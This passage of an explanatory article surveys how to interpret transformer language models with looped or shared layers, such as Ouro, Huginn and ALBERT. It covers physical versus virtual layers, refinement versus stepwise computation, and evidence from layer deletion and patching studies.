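# Interpreting transformer models with repeated or shared layers

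## Repeated layers and the question of what a layer does

A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models. It converts each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next token. In most transformers, each layer has its own weights, the numbers learned in training. Weight tying, or weight sharing, means using the same weights at more than one depth of the network. A looped transformer runs the same stack of layers more than once before it gives an output, and each complete pass through the shared stack is called a loop. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, applies the name to any transformer that gets some or all of its depth by repeating layers. This includes ALBERT, an older text encoder that uses one set of weights for all its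 layers.

Engineers loop layers mainly to get more computation out of fewer stored weights. Looping also appeals to people who study how networks work internally, because a model that runs one layer 48 times seems to give them only one thing to explain, while a model with 48 different layers gives them at least 48. Whether there is really only one depends on the meaning of "what a layer does". The phrase has two meanings, which are no longer interchangeable once a layer runs twice.

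### Inside one layer

Between layers, a transformer holds one vector for each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

Each layer adds to the stream twice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the two additions as h′ = h + Attn(h), followed by h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where h is the stream entering the layer and h″ is the stream leaving it. These equations leave out the normalisation steps, which rescale vectors to keep their size under control.

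Attn stands for attention, the step that moves information between token positions. An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can draw on. These weights, called the attention pattern, add up to one. The head uses them to average vectors computed from those positions, called values, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head draws on is separable from what it copies from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

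Because layers only add, the stream at any depth equals the original token embedding plus every contribution so far. Write f for everything one layer adds. In an ordinary transformer the sum runs h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₁) + f₃(h₂), with a different function at each depth. Tie the weights and it becomes h₀ + f(h₀) + f(h₁) + f(h₂). There is now one function to explain, but there are still three contributions, and they differ because the function receives a different state each time. (The plain sum is an idealisation. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, point out that two of the best-known looped models, Ouro and Huginn, also normalise the stream itself, which rescales what earlier layers put there.)

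### Which layers repeat

The simplest design repeats a single layer. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) built an encoder and a decoder that each apply one layer repeatedly, updating the vectors at all positions in parallel. The layer consists of attention and a "transition function", which is either a small feed-forward network or a convolution. Before each step, the model adds to the state a fixed signal that encodes the token's position and the step number. The layer could therefore behave differently at two steps simply because the step number differs. One version also lets each position stop early. A small trained function gives a halting probability at each step, and once the running total for a position passes a threshold, the model copies that position's state forward unchanged while the others continue.

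Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) released Ouro in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. It comes in two sizes, with 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and 2.6 billion in 48 layers. Both run the whole stack of layers four times, and with a single loop they would be ordinary language models. At the end of each loop, the output layer produces a next-token prediction and an exit gate gives a probability of stopping there. Training scores the predictions from all four loops, weighted by the gate's probabilities, and an entropy term stops the gate from putting all its weight on the last loop. Zhu and colleagues began training with 24 layers and eight loops, cut the loops to four when training became unstable, and then made the 48-layer version by duplicating the 24 layers. Half of the larger model's stored layers therefore started as copies of the other half, although later training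 could make them differ.

Nanbeige4.2-3B is a simpler case because it always sends the hidden states through the same stack of layers twice (Nanbeige LLM Lab, *Nanbeige4.2-3B*, 2026). The lab trained the model in looped form from the start and settled on two passes because more slowed training for little gain. The stack has 22 layers, according to a 2026 article on looped transformers by the technical writer Sebastian Raschka.

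Huginn loops only its middle layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide its eight stored layers into a prelude of two, a core of four and a coda of two. The prelude runs once to encode the text as e. The core, R, starts from a random state s₀ and computes sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for as many loops as the user asks for. The coda then runs once to produce the prediction. Training used a random number of loops, with a mean of about 32, computed the loss only on the final output, and backpropagated through at most the last eight loops.

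Feeding e into the core again at the start of every loop is called input injection. Geiping and colleagues explain it by analogy with gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps that reduce some error measure. Each step needs both the current guess and the data that define the error. If the data entered only as the starting guess, the procedure would have nothing to check later guesses against. The random start serves a related aim, which is for the core to settle on the same state wherever it begins. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the core the loop number, as the Universal Transformer does, but dropped the idea because it worked against that aim. Huginn's core therefore doesn't receive the loop number, so if two of its loops behave differently on the same text, the difference has to come from the state.

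It is uncertain whether any of the largest commercial models loop their layers. According to Raschka, the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI had not confirmed the report when Raschka wrote. Raschka thinks the report is probably right, but credits most of the model's quality to its training.

### Counting layers twice

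A transformer with repeated layers has two layer counts. A physical layer is a layer's stored weights, counted once no matter how often the model applies them. A virtual layer is one application of a physical layer during a forward pass, the run from input to output.

| Model | What repeats | Physical layers | Virtual layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer (encoder) | one layer, T times | 1 | T |
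| Nanbeige4.2-3B | whole stack, twice | 22 | 22 × 2 = 44 |
| Ouro-2.6B | whole stack, 4 times | 48 | 48 × 4 = 192 |
| Huginn, r = 16 loops | core of 4 layers | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 | 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 |
| Huginn, r = 32 loops | core of 4 layers | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 | 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 |

The amount of computation depends on the virtual layer count. Raschka notes that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 distinct layers, but needs only half the storage for layer weights.

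Models that store the same number of layers and apply the same number can still loop them differently. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, compare an Ouro-style design (28 layers, looped four times) with a Huginn-style one (8 layers, then 12 layers looped eight times, then 8 more). Both store 28 layers and apply 112. Le and colleagues point out that two layers A and B can run as A, B, A, B or as A, A, B, B. Both orders use each layer equally often but can transform the state differently. They also distinguish strict sharing, where every loop uses exactly the same weights, from relaxed sharing, where each loop has its own small correction.

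To study a looped model, researchers have to number every virtual layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) numbers Ouro's as 48 × loop + layer, counting both from zero, so the weights at position 10 in the stack appear as virtual layers 10, 58, 106 and 154. Standard recording software attaches to a physical layer, and on a looped model it overwrites its recording each time that layer runs. It therefore keeps only the last loop's state, and it gives no error message.

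### Function and role

A layer's function is the map from inputs to outputs that its weights define. The role of one application of a layer is what it contributes to the answer, given the state it receives. Under strict weight tying, every application of a layer has the same function, so virtual layers 10, 58, 106 and 154 of Ouro all compute the same map. Their roles may still differ, because each receives a different state.

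One layer could fill several roles because its computation depends on its input. An attention head computes its pattern from the current state. If loop one changes the vector at some position, the same matrices can produce a different pattern in loop two, and the head will copy from a different token. In the MLP, the nonlinear step silences some units and passes others depending on the incoming vector, so different loops can use largely different parts of the same matrices. This dependence on input also affects memory use. Language models store the attention keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. As Raschka explains, Nanbeige needs separate stores for its two passes, because block 1 has the same weights in both but receives different states, and so produces different keys and values.

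Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, observe that a training loss that scores only the final answer does not require any particular sequence of intermediate steps. They use a task in which the model starts at a node in a graph and must follow a given number of arrows. A model that has to follow eight arrows in six loops cannot simply follow one arrow per loop, whatever its weights, because that would cover only six arrows.

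A layer in an ordinary transformer also receives different states for different texts, so its role can vary from prompt to prompt. Interpretability researchers have always had to deal with this. In a looped model, a layer's role can also vary within a single run, because the layer is applied repeatedly.

Looped models give researchers fewer weights to explain. At sixteen loops, four stored layers account for 64 of Huginn's 68 virtual layers. Any fact that follows from the weights alone holds in every loop. For example, if a head's matrices make it match a pronoun to an earlier name whenever the stream marks both in a certain way, they do so in every loop. Researchers also have some reason to expect states from different loops to use a similar code, since the same matrices must work with all of them.

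Sharing a layer may not make the model easier to interpret in practice. Layer 10 of an ordinary model runs at one point in the computation, so its weights can specialise for that point. Under tying, as Le and colleagues note, the learning signals from several loops accumulate on the same weights. The result might be one operation that is useful in every loop. It might equally be several operations packed into the same matrices, each active only for certain states, in which case the shared layer is harder to describe than any single layer it replaced. Knowing the fact about pronouns and names is also not enough to establish whether the stream ever contains those marks in loop twelve, which requires examining that loop.

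Deleting a head from the shared weights removes it from every loop at once, so a drop in accuracy shows that the head matters in at least one loop but not which. To test the head's role in one virtual layer, the experimenter has to intervene only there and leave the other applications of the same weights unchanged.

### Refinement, steps and switching

Descriptions of looped models often conflate two different processes, iterative refinement and step-by-step computation. In iterative refinement, each loop makes a small correction that moves one estimate closer to its final value, whereas in step-by-step computation, each loop does a new piece of work that depends on the results of earlier loops. Dehghani and colleagues write that the Universal Transformer "iteratively refines its representations". Zhu and colleagues say looping can be read as a latent chain of thought, meaning reasoning carried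 out in the hidden states instead of in written words, that progressively refines the representation.

The toy example below shows how different they are and includes a case that fits neither description well. In each row, the same rule runs at every step.

| | Start | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Pointer | A | B | C | D | E |
| Switching rule | 2, "add" | 8, "halve" | 4, "stop" | 4, "stop" | 4, "stop" |

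Each loop replaces the estimate x with x + (8 − x)/2, which halves its distance from 8. The error goes 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5. Every intermediate value is a rough version of the final answer, so stopping early still gives a useful result.

Suppose a pointer starts at node A of a graph whose arrows run from A to B to C to D, and each loop moves it along one arrow. If the question is where three moves from A lead, the answer is D. After one loop the pointer is at B, which is a partial result that the next loop needs, not a rough version of D.

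The switching rule works on a number with a label. When the label is "add", it adds 6 and changes the label to "halve". When the label is "halve", it halves the number and changes the label to "stop". When the label is "stop", it changes nothing. Starting from "add", the same function adds in the first loop, halves in the second and does nothing in the third. In a transformer, the label could be a direction in the residual stream, and the additions and halvings could be done by groups of MLP units that respond only when that direction is present. The estimate and the pointer also depend on their states, as any function does, but a single description, such as "halve the gap" or "follow one arrow", covers every loop in those examples and can't do so for the switching rule.

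A researcher who could see only the states would start by decoding them. Values that steadily approach one number suggest refinement, while distinct partial results in the right order suggest steps. The switching rule produces 2, 8, 4, 4, which seems to fit neither pattern until the researcher finds the label.

Intervening on the state during a run gives stronger evidence. Changing the estimate after loop two from 6 to 2 makes the next values 5, 6.5 and 7.25 instead of 7, 7.5 and 7.75. The difference from the undisturbed run shrinks from 4 to 2, 1 and then 0.5, because each loop corrects towards the same target. Moving the pointer from C to a node Q on a separate path sends the next loop to Q's neighbour, and the pointer never returns to the original path. Later loops here need the earlier result in the sense that they continue from whichever node it was. For the switching rule, the most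 informative experiment is to change the label and keep the number. With the number 2 and the label "halve", the first loop gives 1 instead of 8, so the label determines which operation runs. In a model with a step signal, such as the Universal Transformer, the experimenter would also have to change the signal and the state separately, since either could be responsible for the change in output.

Running extra loops does not always distinguish refinement from other processes. The estimate stays near 8 while the pointer moves past D, but the pointer would also stay at D if D's arrow pointed back to D. The switching rule also stops changing anything after two loops. A process that stops changing may therefore have finished refining, run out of steps, or switched itself off.

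Averages can mislead in a similar way. Suppose thirty graph questions need one move, thirty need two and thirty need three, and the pointer stays put once it arrives. Accuracy after each loop is 33%, 67% and 100%. In each run, the answer is wrong until the loop in which it becomes exactly right, but the average rises steadily, as though every answer were gradually improving, so evidence for refinement has to come from single runs.

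### Tools for looking inside

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state to show which words the model would predict from that state. It needs no training and gives a prediction at every depth, so it is the obvious way to track how an answer forms. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns that its output can be hard to interpret because a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. A nonsensical readout may mean only that the state represents information in a form the output layer cannot decode.

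A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to extract a given fact from an intermediate state, such as which node a pointer is on. Probes can detect information that the logit lens misses because they do not depend on the output layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether any later layer uses it.

Activation patching tests whether an internal value affects a model's output by replacing it with the corresponding value from another run. It can also test two parts of an attention head separately. Wu and colleagues combined the attention pattern from one run with the value vectors from another, which separates which positions the head attends to from what information it takes from them.

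A fixed point is a state that another loop leaves unchanged. The state can still change from layer to layer within the loop, as long as it returns to the same value at the end. Researchers look for fixed points by running many more loops than usual and measuring how much the state changes after each one. In some looped language models, the state settles.

Deep supervision trains the state at the end of every loop, not only the last, to predict the output. This also affects what the other tools can show. Ouro uses deep supervision, but Huginn does not. When the logit lens finds a sensible next word at the end of Ouro's first loop, that is partly because the training loss rewarded the model for having one there. Finding one in the middle of Huginn's core would be more surprising, and failing to find one would be less informative, because nothing in training required those states to be decodable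 by the output layer.

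## Ordinary networks that refine an answer without repeating weights

Most of the networks that researchers describe as refining an answer have separate weights in every layer. They are the baseline for looped models, because if they already refine an answer without repeating weights, the loop may contribute little to refinement in a looped model.

### A criterion from image networks

Work on image classifiers produced a precise definition of refinement. A residual network, or ResNet, is a stack of blocks that each add to a running state, much as transformer layers add to the residual stream. Block i turns the state hᵢ into hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ). In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) asked when such an addition counts as refinement.

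Let L(h) be the loss, or error, that the network would have if it sent the state h straight to its final classifier. For a small update, a first-order expansion gives

L(hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)) ≈ L(hᵢ) + Fᵢ(hᵢ) · ∂L/∂hᵢ

The gradient ∂L/∂hᵢ points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss. If the dot product is negative, the update points at least partly against the gradient, and the loss falls. Repeating the expansion at every later block gives the final loss as L(hᵢ) plus a sum of such products. Training lowers the final loss, so it tends to push the products below zero. By this criterion, a block refines if its update is small and points against the loss gradient. The update has to be small because the approximation drops terms of order F² and above.

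Jastrzębski and colleagues tested four ResNets on CIFAR-10 image classification. The updates pointed against the gradient in every block, and more strongly in the higher ones. The blocks differed much more in the size of their updates than in the direction. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, and removing them sharply reduced accuracy. Later blocks made small changes, and removing any one of them had little effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks build new representations and later ones refine them. In the other two networks, which have extra convolution layers between groups of blocks, the early blocks changed the state less and no single block was critical.

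The criterion is fairly easy to satisfy. In the last block of ResNet-110, one of the four networks, the cosine between update and gradient was about −0.1. The state there has 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016. The alignment is therefore well above chance, but only 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The criterion also doesn't require any two blocks to make the same correction, so one block could separate cats from dogs and the next could separate ships from lorries, and both would satisfy it.

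### What happened when the blocks shared weights

If the later blocks all did the same job, one block could replace many. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained ResNet-110 for 20 extra steps. The state grew out of control until they scaled down the block's output. With scaling, accuracy on test images that were close to switching class rose from 43% to 53%. There were only about 51 such images, so the gain was about five images, and the loss on the test set went up.

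They then trained a ResNet-110 with shared weights from the start. The network has three stages of 18 blocks each, and within each stage every block from the fifth onwards used the same weights. This version did worse on validation images than an ordinary ResNet-38 with about as many parameters. Applying the same operation repeatedly made the activations explode before training began.

Jastrzębski and colleagues remedied this by no longer sharing batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their mean and spread over a batch of images and then applies a learned scale and shift. They gave each application of the shared block its own statistics, scale and shift, and started the scales at a low value.

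| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, nothing shared | about 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| ResNet-110, shared blocks, separate normalisation | about 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| ResNet-110, nothing shared | about 1.74 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

The shared network now did better than the small network it was compared with on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, which has 100 classes. It still did worse than the unshared ResNet-110. Separate statistics were the most important part of the remedy, probably because the states reaching the block at different depths differed in scale and spread. In the terms of Le and colleagues' review, this is relaxed sharing, because the shared block needed an adjustment for each place where it ran. Even the version that worked therefore isn't a case of one strictly identical layer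 refining an answer.

### Predictions that form layer by layer

The logit lens helped popularize the idea that language models refine their predictions from layer to layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that GPT-2's intermediate predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. The method is less reliable on other models. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the logit lens's top prediction is often just the input token in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M.

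The tuned lens is a repaired version of the logit lens. For each layer of a frozen model, it adds a translator (a matrix and a bias vector) that converts the layer's state into the form the output layer expects. Each translator is trained so that the decoded prediction matches the model's own final prediction. With these translators, the decoded predictions improved smoothly with depth. A translator trained for one layer also worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. Neighbouring layers therefore use similar codes even though they share no weights, which weakens the case for attributing a common code across loops to weight tying.

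Smooth trajectories are consistent with refinement but don't establish it. A translator measures how well a simple formula can predict the final output from a given depth. That prediction would also improve during a step-by-step computation, since each partial result narrows down the possible answers. Averaging over many tokens can also hide sudden jumps, as with the earlier graph questions.

### Deleting, swapping and reordering layers

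Interventions provide stronger evidence than decoding. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers, on a million tokens of text. In one test they deleted a single layer, so the stream continued unchanged to the next one. In the other they swapped two adjacent layers. They did not retrain the models, and each change lasted only for the run, unlike the permanent removal used to compress models.

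Deleting one layer or swapping two left the models with 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, except at the ends of the stack. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, as was swapping the last two in Pythia. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some layers can run in either order.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose four stages of inference:

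- **Detokenization.** The first layers merge nearby tokens into words and names. Attention is at its most local here.
- **Feature engineering.** Up to about the midpoint, layers build up information about the context. Probes become much more accurate, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token.
- **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and the decoded prediction moves quickly towards the final one.
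- **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them.

Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that individual tokens may follow other paths. If the account is roughly right, the first half of the model builds a description of the context, and only the second half refines a prediction. Researchers have since looked for similar stages inside the individual loops of looped models.

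In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged blocks of middle layers, mainly in Llama2-7B (32 layers) and the text encoder BERT-Large (24 layers). They kept Llama2 frozen, while BERT's standard evaluation includes some fine-tuning. They skipped the middle layers, reversed them, shuffled them, or ran them all in parallel on the same input and averaged the outputs. In another version, they fed that average back in and repeated the parallel step three times. They also replaced every middle layer with a copy of the centre one.

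Copying the centre layer did by far the most damage, and scores soon fell to chance. Skipping the layers was the next worst, followed by running them in parallel, reversing them and shuffling them. The looped parallel version did the least harm. A layer in the wrong place is therefore usually better than no layer. This means the middle layers can use one another's output and each adds something useful.

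Sun and colleagues infer from the copying test that middle layers perform different functions. That may well be true, but a layer could also fail the test because it was never trained to run twice. The centre layer had never received its own output during training, and repeating it pushed the state away from what later layers had learned to process. The last block of ResNet-110 also failed when repeated, until Jastrzębski and colleagues scaled its output.

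Most of the changes hurt mathematical and reasoning tasks more than tests of common sense. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends more on the order of the layers. Another possible cause is that a maths solution runs over many tokens and one wrong digit can ruin it, so slight damage to every token adds up. In Sun and colleagues' example, the parallel version of Llama2 set up the right sums but then gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50.

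### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested more directly whether later layers compose new results or only adjust the output. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, on ten maths word problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions considerably, much more than skipping one in the second half, although both affected the current prediction about as much.

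Csordás and colleagues then skipped the layer only at earlier token positions and measured the effect on later ones. If the layer computes a partial result that later positions reuse through attention, skipping it should affect those positions. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few near the top. The logit lens prediction also started to approach the final output at about the midpoint. They conclude that the second half mainly adjusts the probabilities for the current token.

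If a model solved problems by composing partial results, harder problems should make more use of deep layers. To check this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score,

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

where eₗ is the effect of layer l on computations at later tokens. The score is an average layer number, weighted by importance. It stayed flat as problems in the MATH dataset got harder, and as questions in MQuAKE, a dataset of linked factual questions, needed more steps. They used 20 examples at each level.

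They also trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as those halfway up each model, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers.

These results are good evidence that late layers mostly adjust the output, but weaker evidence that the model never composes results. A flat depth score means that harder questions don't move the work to deeper layers, but the first half of the network could still compose results for both easy and hard questions. Csordás and colleagues also found pairs of layers in which one builds directly on the other's output. A model that writes out its working can also spread a hard problem over more tokens without using more depth for each one.

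The possible exception in their study is MoEUT, a variant of the Universal Transformer with shared layers, in which each token uses only some of the weights. Csordás and colleagues trained it and a standard transformer on maths problems, then erased the state of individual tokens at different depths to see how deep in the network that state still mattered. MoEUT used more of its depth, and the depth it used seemed to vary more with the input. But this part of the study covers only four examples, and the standard transformers trained on the same data also used more depth for later steps. Weight sharing may lead a model to use more of its depth, but the training data evidently matters too.

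### What surviving a lost layer proves

Researchers often cite robustness to layer deletion as evidence for iterative refinement. They argue that if every layer moves the same estimate towards the answer, the remaining layers can make up for a deleted one. Other mechanisms also produce this robustness. In the toy networks below, four steps add to a total, and the answer is correct whenever the total ends above 5.

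| How the steps work | Additions, intact | Total | Additions without step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement: each step halves the gap to 8 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 7.5 | 4, –, 2, 1 | 7 |
| Redundancy: fixed additions, more than enough | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 7.5 | 4, –, 1, 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Backup: step 3 acts only if step 2 did not | 4, 3.5, 0, 0 | 7.5 | 4, –, 3.5, 0 | 7.5 |
| Counterweight: step 3 cancels half of step 2 | 6, 3, −1.5, 0 | 7.5 | 6, –, 0, 0 | 6 |

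All four networks still answer correctly without step 2, so correct answers alone aren't enough to identify the mechanism. The later steps' additions are more informative because they stay the same under redundancy but all grow under refinement.

Lad and colleagues favour an explanation based on redundancy, in which many shallow sub-networks contribute separately to the output. The small changes that Csordás and colleagues saw in the second half of Llama also look more like fixed contributions than corrections, because a correction should grow when an earlier one is missing.

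Other experiments did find that later layers respond to changes in earlier ones. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it recalled facts. A later attention layer often then added more to the score of the model's preferred token, and late MLPs that normally lower that score lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. This needn't contradict Csordás and colleagues, who measured changes in a layer's whole output vector, because a small change in that vector can make a large difference to one token's score.

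In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads and traced part of this "self-repair" to the final normalisation step rather than to any later layer. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and boosts every remaining contribution. By their rough estimate, this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the correct token. The total amount of repair varied widely between tokens.

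Rushing and Nanda still consider iterative inference a plausible partial explanation. If a head doesn't do its job, the signal that the job needs doing may stay in the stream, and a later head can respond to it. They found some support for this in GPT-2 Medium, where certain heads contribute less when each head's own output is added to its input, as if the job were already done. But heads that do basic work, such as looking up the previous token, don't seem to get repaired, which counts against the explanation.

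Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair is usually a counterweight. They studied true-or-false judgements in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. They weakened and reversed that signal in steps, rather than deleting it, and measured how 81 later components responded. Fifty-two components pushed harder for the correct verdict as the signal weakened, 16 moved with the signal, and 13 showed no reliable response. The responses were nearly linear, which is evidence against a backup that switches on only after a failure.

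A straight line is also consistent with refinement. In the toy network, the refining step adds (8 − x)/2, which also rises linearly as the estimate x falls. The direction of the push in the intact model is stronger evidence. A refining step moves the estimate towards the answer, but the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues examined most closely pushed against the correct verdict until the signal had weakened enough. They could still be refining something else, such as how confident the model should be.

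### Tabular models and a looped replacement

*Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six transformers that take labelled rows of a table as examples and predict the labels of new rows, such as whether a bank customer will leave. Because the models are small, the researchers could test every layer on 49 datasets.

Skipping an early layer usually did the most harm, and skipping a middle or late one did little. Running certain layers twice slightly improved two of the models, as expected if layers refine an answer. Sun and colleagues found the opposite when they repeated Llama2's centre layer many times. Swapping adjacent layers hurt these models more than it hurts language models, whereas it would make no difference if all the layers made the same correction.

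Rezaei Balef and colleagues also tried to distinguish redundancy from repair. They trained a separate decoder for each layer, skipped one layer, and tracked the accuracy of the prediction through the layers after it. Accuracy should hardly drop if the skipped layer was redundant, but should drop and then recover if later layers repair the damage. After they skipped middle and later layers, accuracy often dropped and recovered, while damage from skipping the first layer was usually permanent. This test clearly improves on measuring only the final answer, but the decoders were trained on undamaged states, so part of the initial drop may occur because they decode unfamiliar states poorly, not because information is missing.

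They then tested the recurrent replacement that their results suggested by training three versions of a small tabular model: one with six separate layers, one with a single layer, and a looped one with a single layer that runs six times. The six-layer model has 3,717,514 parameters and the looped model has 750,154, about 20% as many. The single-layer model did clearly worse than the other two. The looped model performed almost identically to the six-layer model but took slightly longer to train (68.8 hours against 62.3).

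This small model's accuracy depends on having six rounds of computation and hardly at all on having six sets of weights. The experiment doesn't show that the six separate layers had all learned the same function, because Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained the looped model from scratch, and it may have reached the same accuracy in a different way.

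## One set of weights for every layer in ALBERT

A much larger language model preceded the looped tabular model. In 2019, Google's text encoder BERT was a standard starting point for classifying text and answering questions about it. BERT reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in hidden words. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen et al., 2019) introduced a version of BERT whose layers all use the same attention weights, MLP weights and normalisation parameters. It was the first widely used language model to share all layer parameters across depth. ALBERT has no input injection and no loop number, so layer 12 differs from layer 3 only in the state it receives.

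The table compares the two families. The score is the average of five tests, which cover question answering, inference between sentences, sentiment in film reviews and reading comprehension in school exams.

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 108 million | 82.3 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 | 768 | 12 million | 80.1 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 334 million | 85.2 |
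| ALBERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 18 million | 82.4 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 24 | 2,048 | 60 million | 85.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 12 | 4,096 | 235 million | 88.7 |

At the same depth and width, ALBERT scored two to three points below BERT. It overtook BERT only when Lan and colleagues made the shared layer much wider. The widest version set records in 2019, all since broken, but it processed training data about a third as fast as BERT-large. Doubling its depth to 24 layers gave similar results.

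### What sharing each part cost

Lan and colleagues also trained 12-layer models whose layers share only some of their weights. They used two token embedding sizes because ALBERT also saves parameters by using smaller embeddings.

| What the layers share | Parameters (embedding 128) | Score | Parameters (embedding 768) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89 million | 81.6 | 108 million | 82.3 |
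| Attention only | 64 million | 81.7 | 83 million | 81.6 |
| MLP only | 38 million | 80.2 | 57 million | 79.5 |
| Everything | 12 million | 80.1 | 31 million | 79.8 |

Sharing the MLP accounts for nearly all of the drop in performance. With the smaller embedding, sharing attention caused no drop. The effect of sharing the MLP also varied by task, lowering the reading-exam score from 67.9 to 64.4 but slightly improving sentiment classification.

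With the larger embedding, sharing the MLP weights lowers ALBERT's score by 2.8 points, while sharing the attention weights lowers it by 0.7. Part of this gap may be due to size. The MLPs hold about two thirds of the layer weights, so sharing them removes 51 million parameters, while sharing attention removes 25 million. The drop per parameter removed is still about twice as large for the MLP, so size may not explain the whole gap, although there is no reason to expect every lost parameter to matter equally. Another possible explanation is that the MLP needs to vary with depth and attention doesn't, which would make some sense because an attention head already adapts its pattern to the state it receives. The scores also come without margins of error. In one case, sharing everything scored 0.3 points higher than sharing only the MLP, so differences of that size are probably noise.

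Translation models gave the opposite result. In *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023), Apple researchers tested a model with six encoder and six decoder layers. When the encoder layers shared one MLP, the score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell only from 35.6 to 35.4. Sharing attention lowered the score more. The researchers then removed the decoder's MLPs and made the shared encoder MLP twelve times as wide. This restored the original parameter count of 228 million and raised the score to 36.5.

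One wide MLP, applied at six depths, did better than twelve separate ones. This result and ALBERT's gains from width both suggest that a shared MLP may mainly lack capacity. But the comparison doesn't isolate capacity, because the shared MLP is twelve times as wide, so applying it six times takes roughly six times as much MLP computation as the original twelve.

Neither experiment shows whether the shared MLP plays the same role at every depth. The small performance loss from sharing attention weights also doesn't show that BERT's 12 attention modules all play the same role, because the shared models, like the looped tabular one, were trained from scratch.

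### Smaller steps that did not die away

Lan and colleagues measured the distance and the angle between each layer's input and output in ALBERT-large and BERT-large. ALBERT's layers changed the state less, and the size of the change varied more smoothly from layer to layer, but neither measure reached zero within 24 layers. Lan and colleagues describe the states as "oscillating rather than converging", whereas layers refining one estimate towards a fixed point should each change the state less than the one before.

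The measurements support the second half of that description better than the first. They show how far the state moves at each layer but not what path it follows. A state could move the same distance each time while swinging between two points, circling, or drifting steadily away. Telling these apart would require comparing each state with states from several layers earlier.

Li and Altafini (2026), in *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method*, worked out where the attention half of ALBERT would lead by itself. They left out the MLP and replaced the normalisation with simple rescaling to unit length. What remains resembles the power method, a procedure that repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix F and rescales it:

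x(t+1) = F x(t) / ‖F x(t)‖

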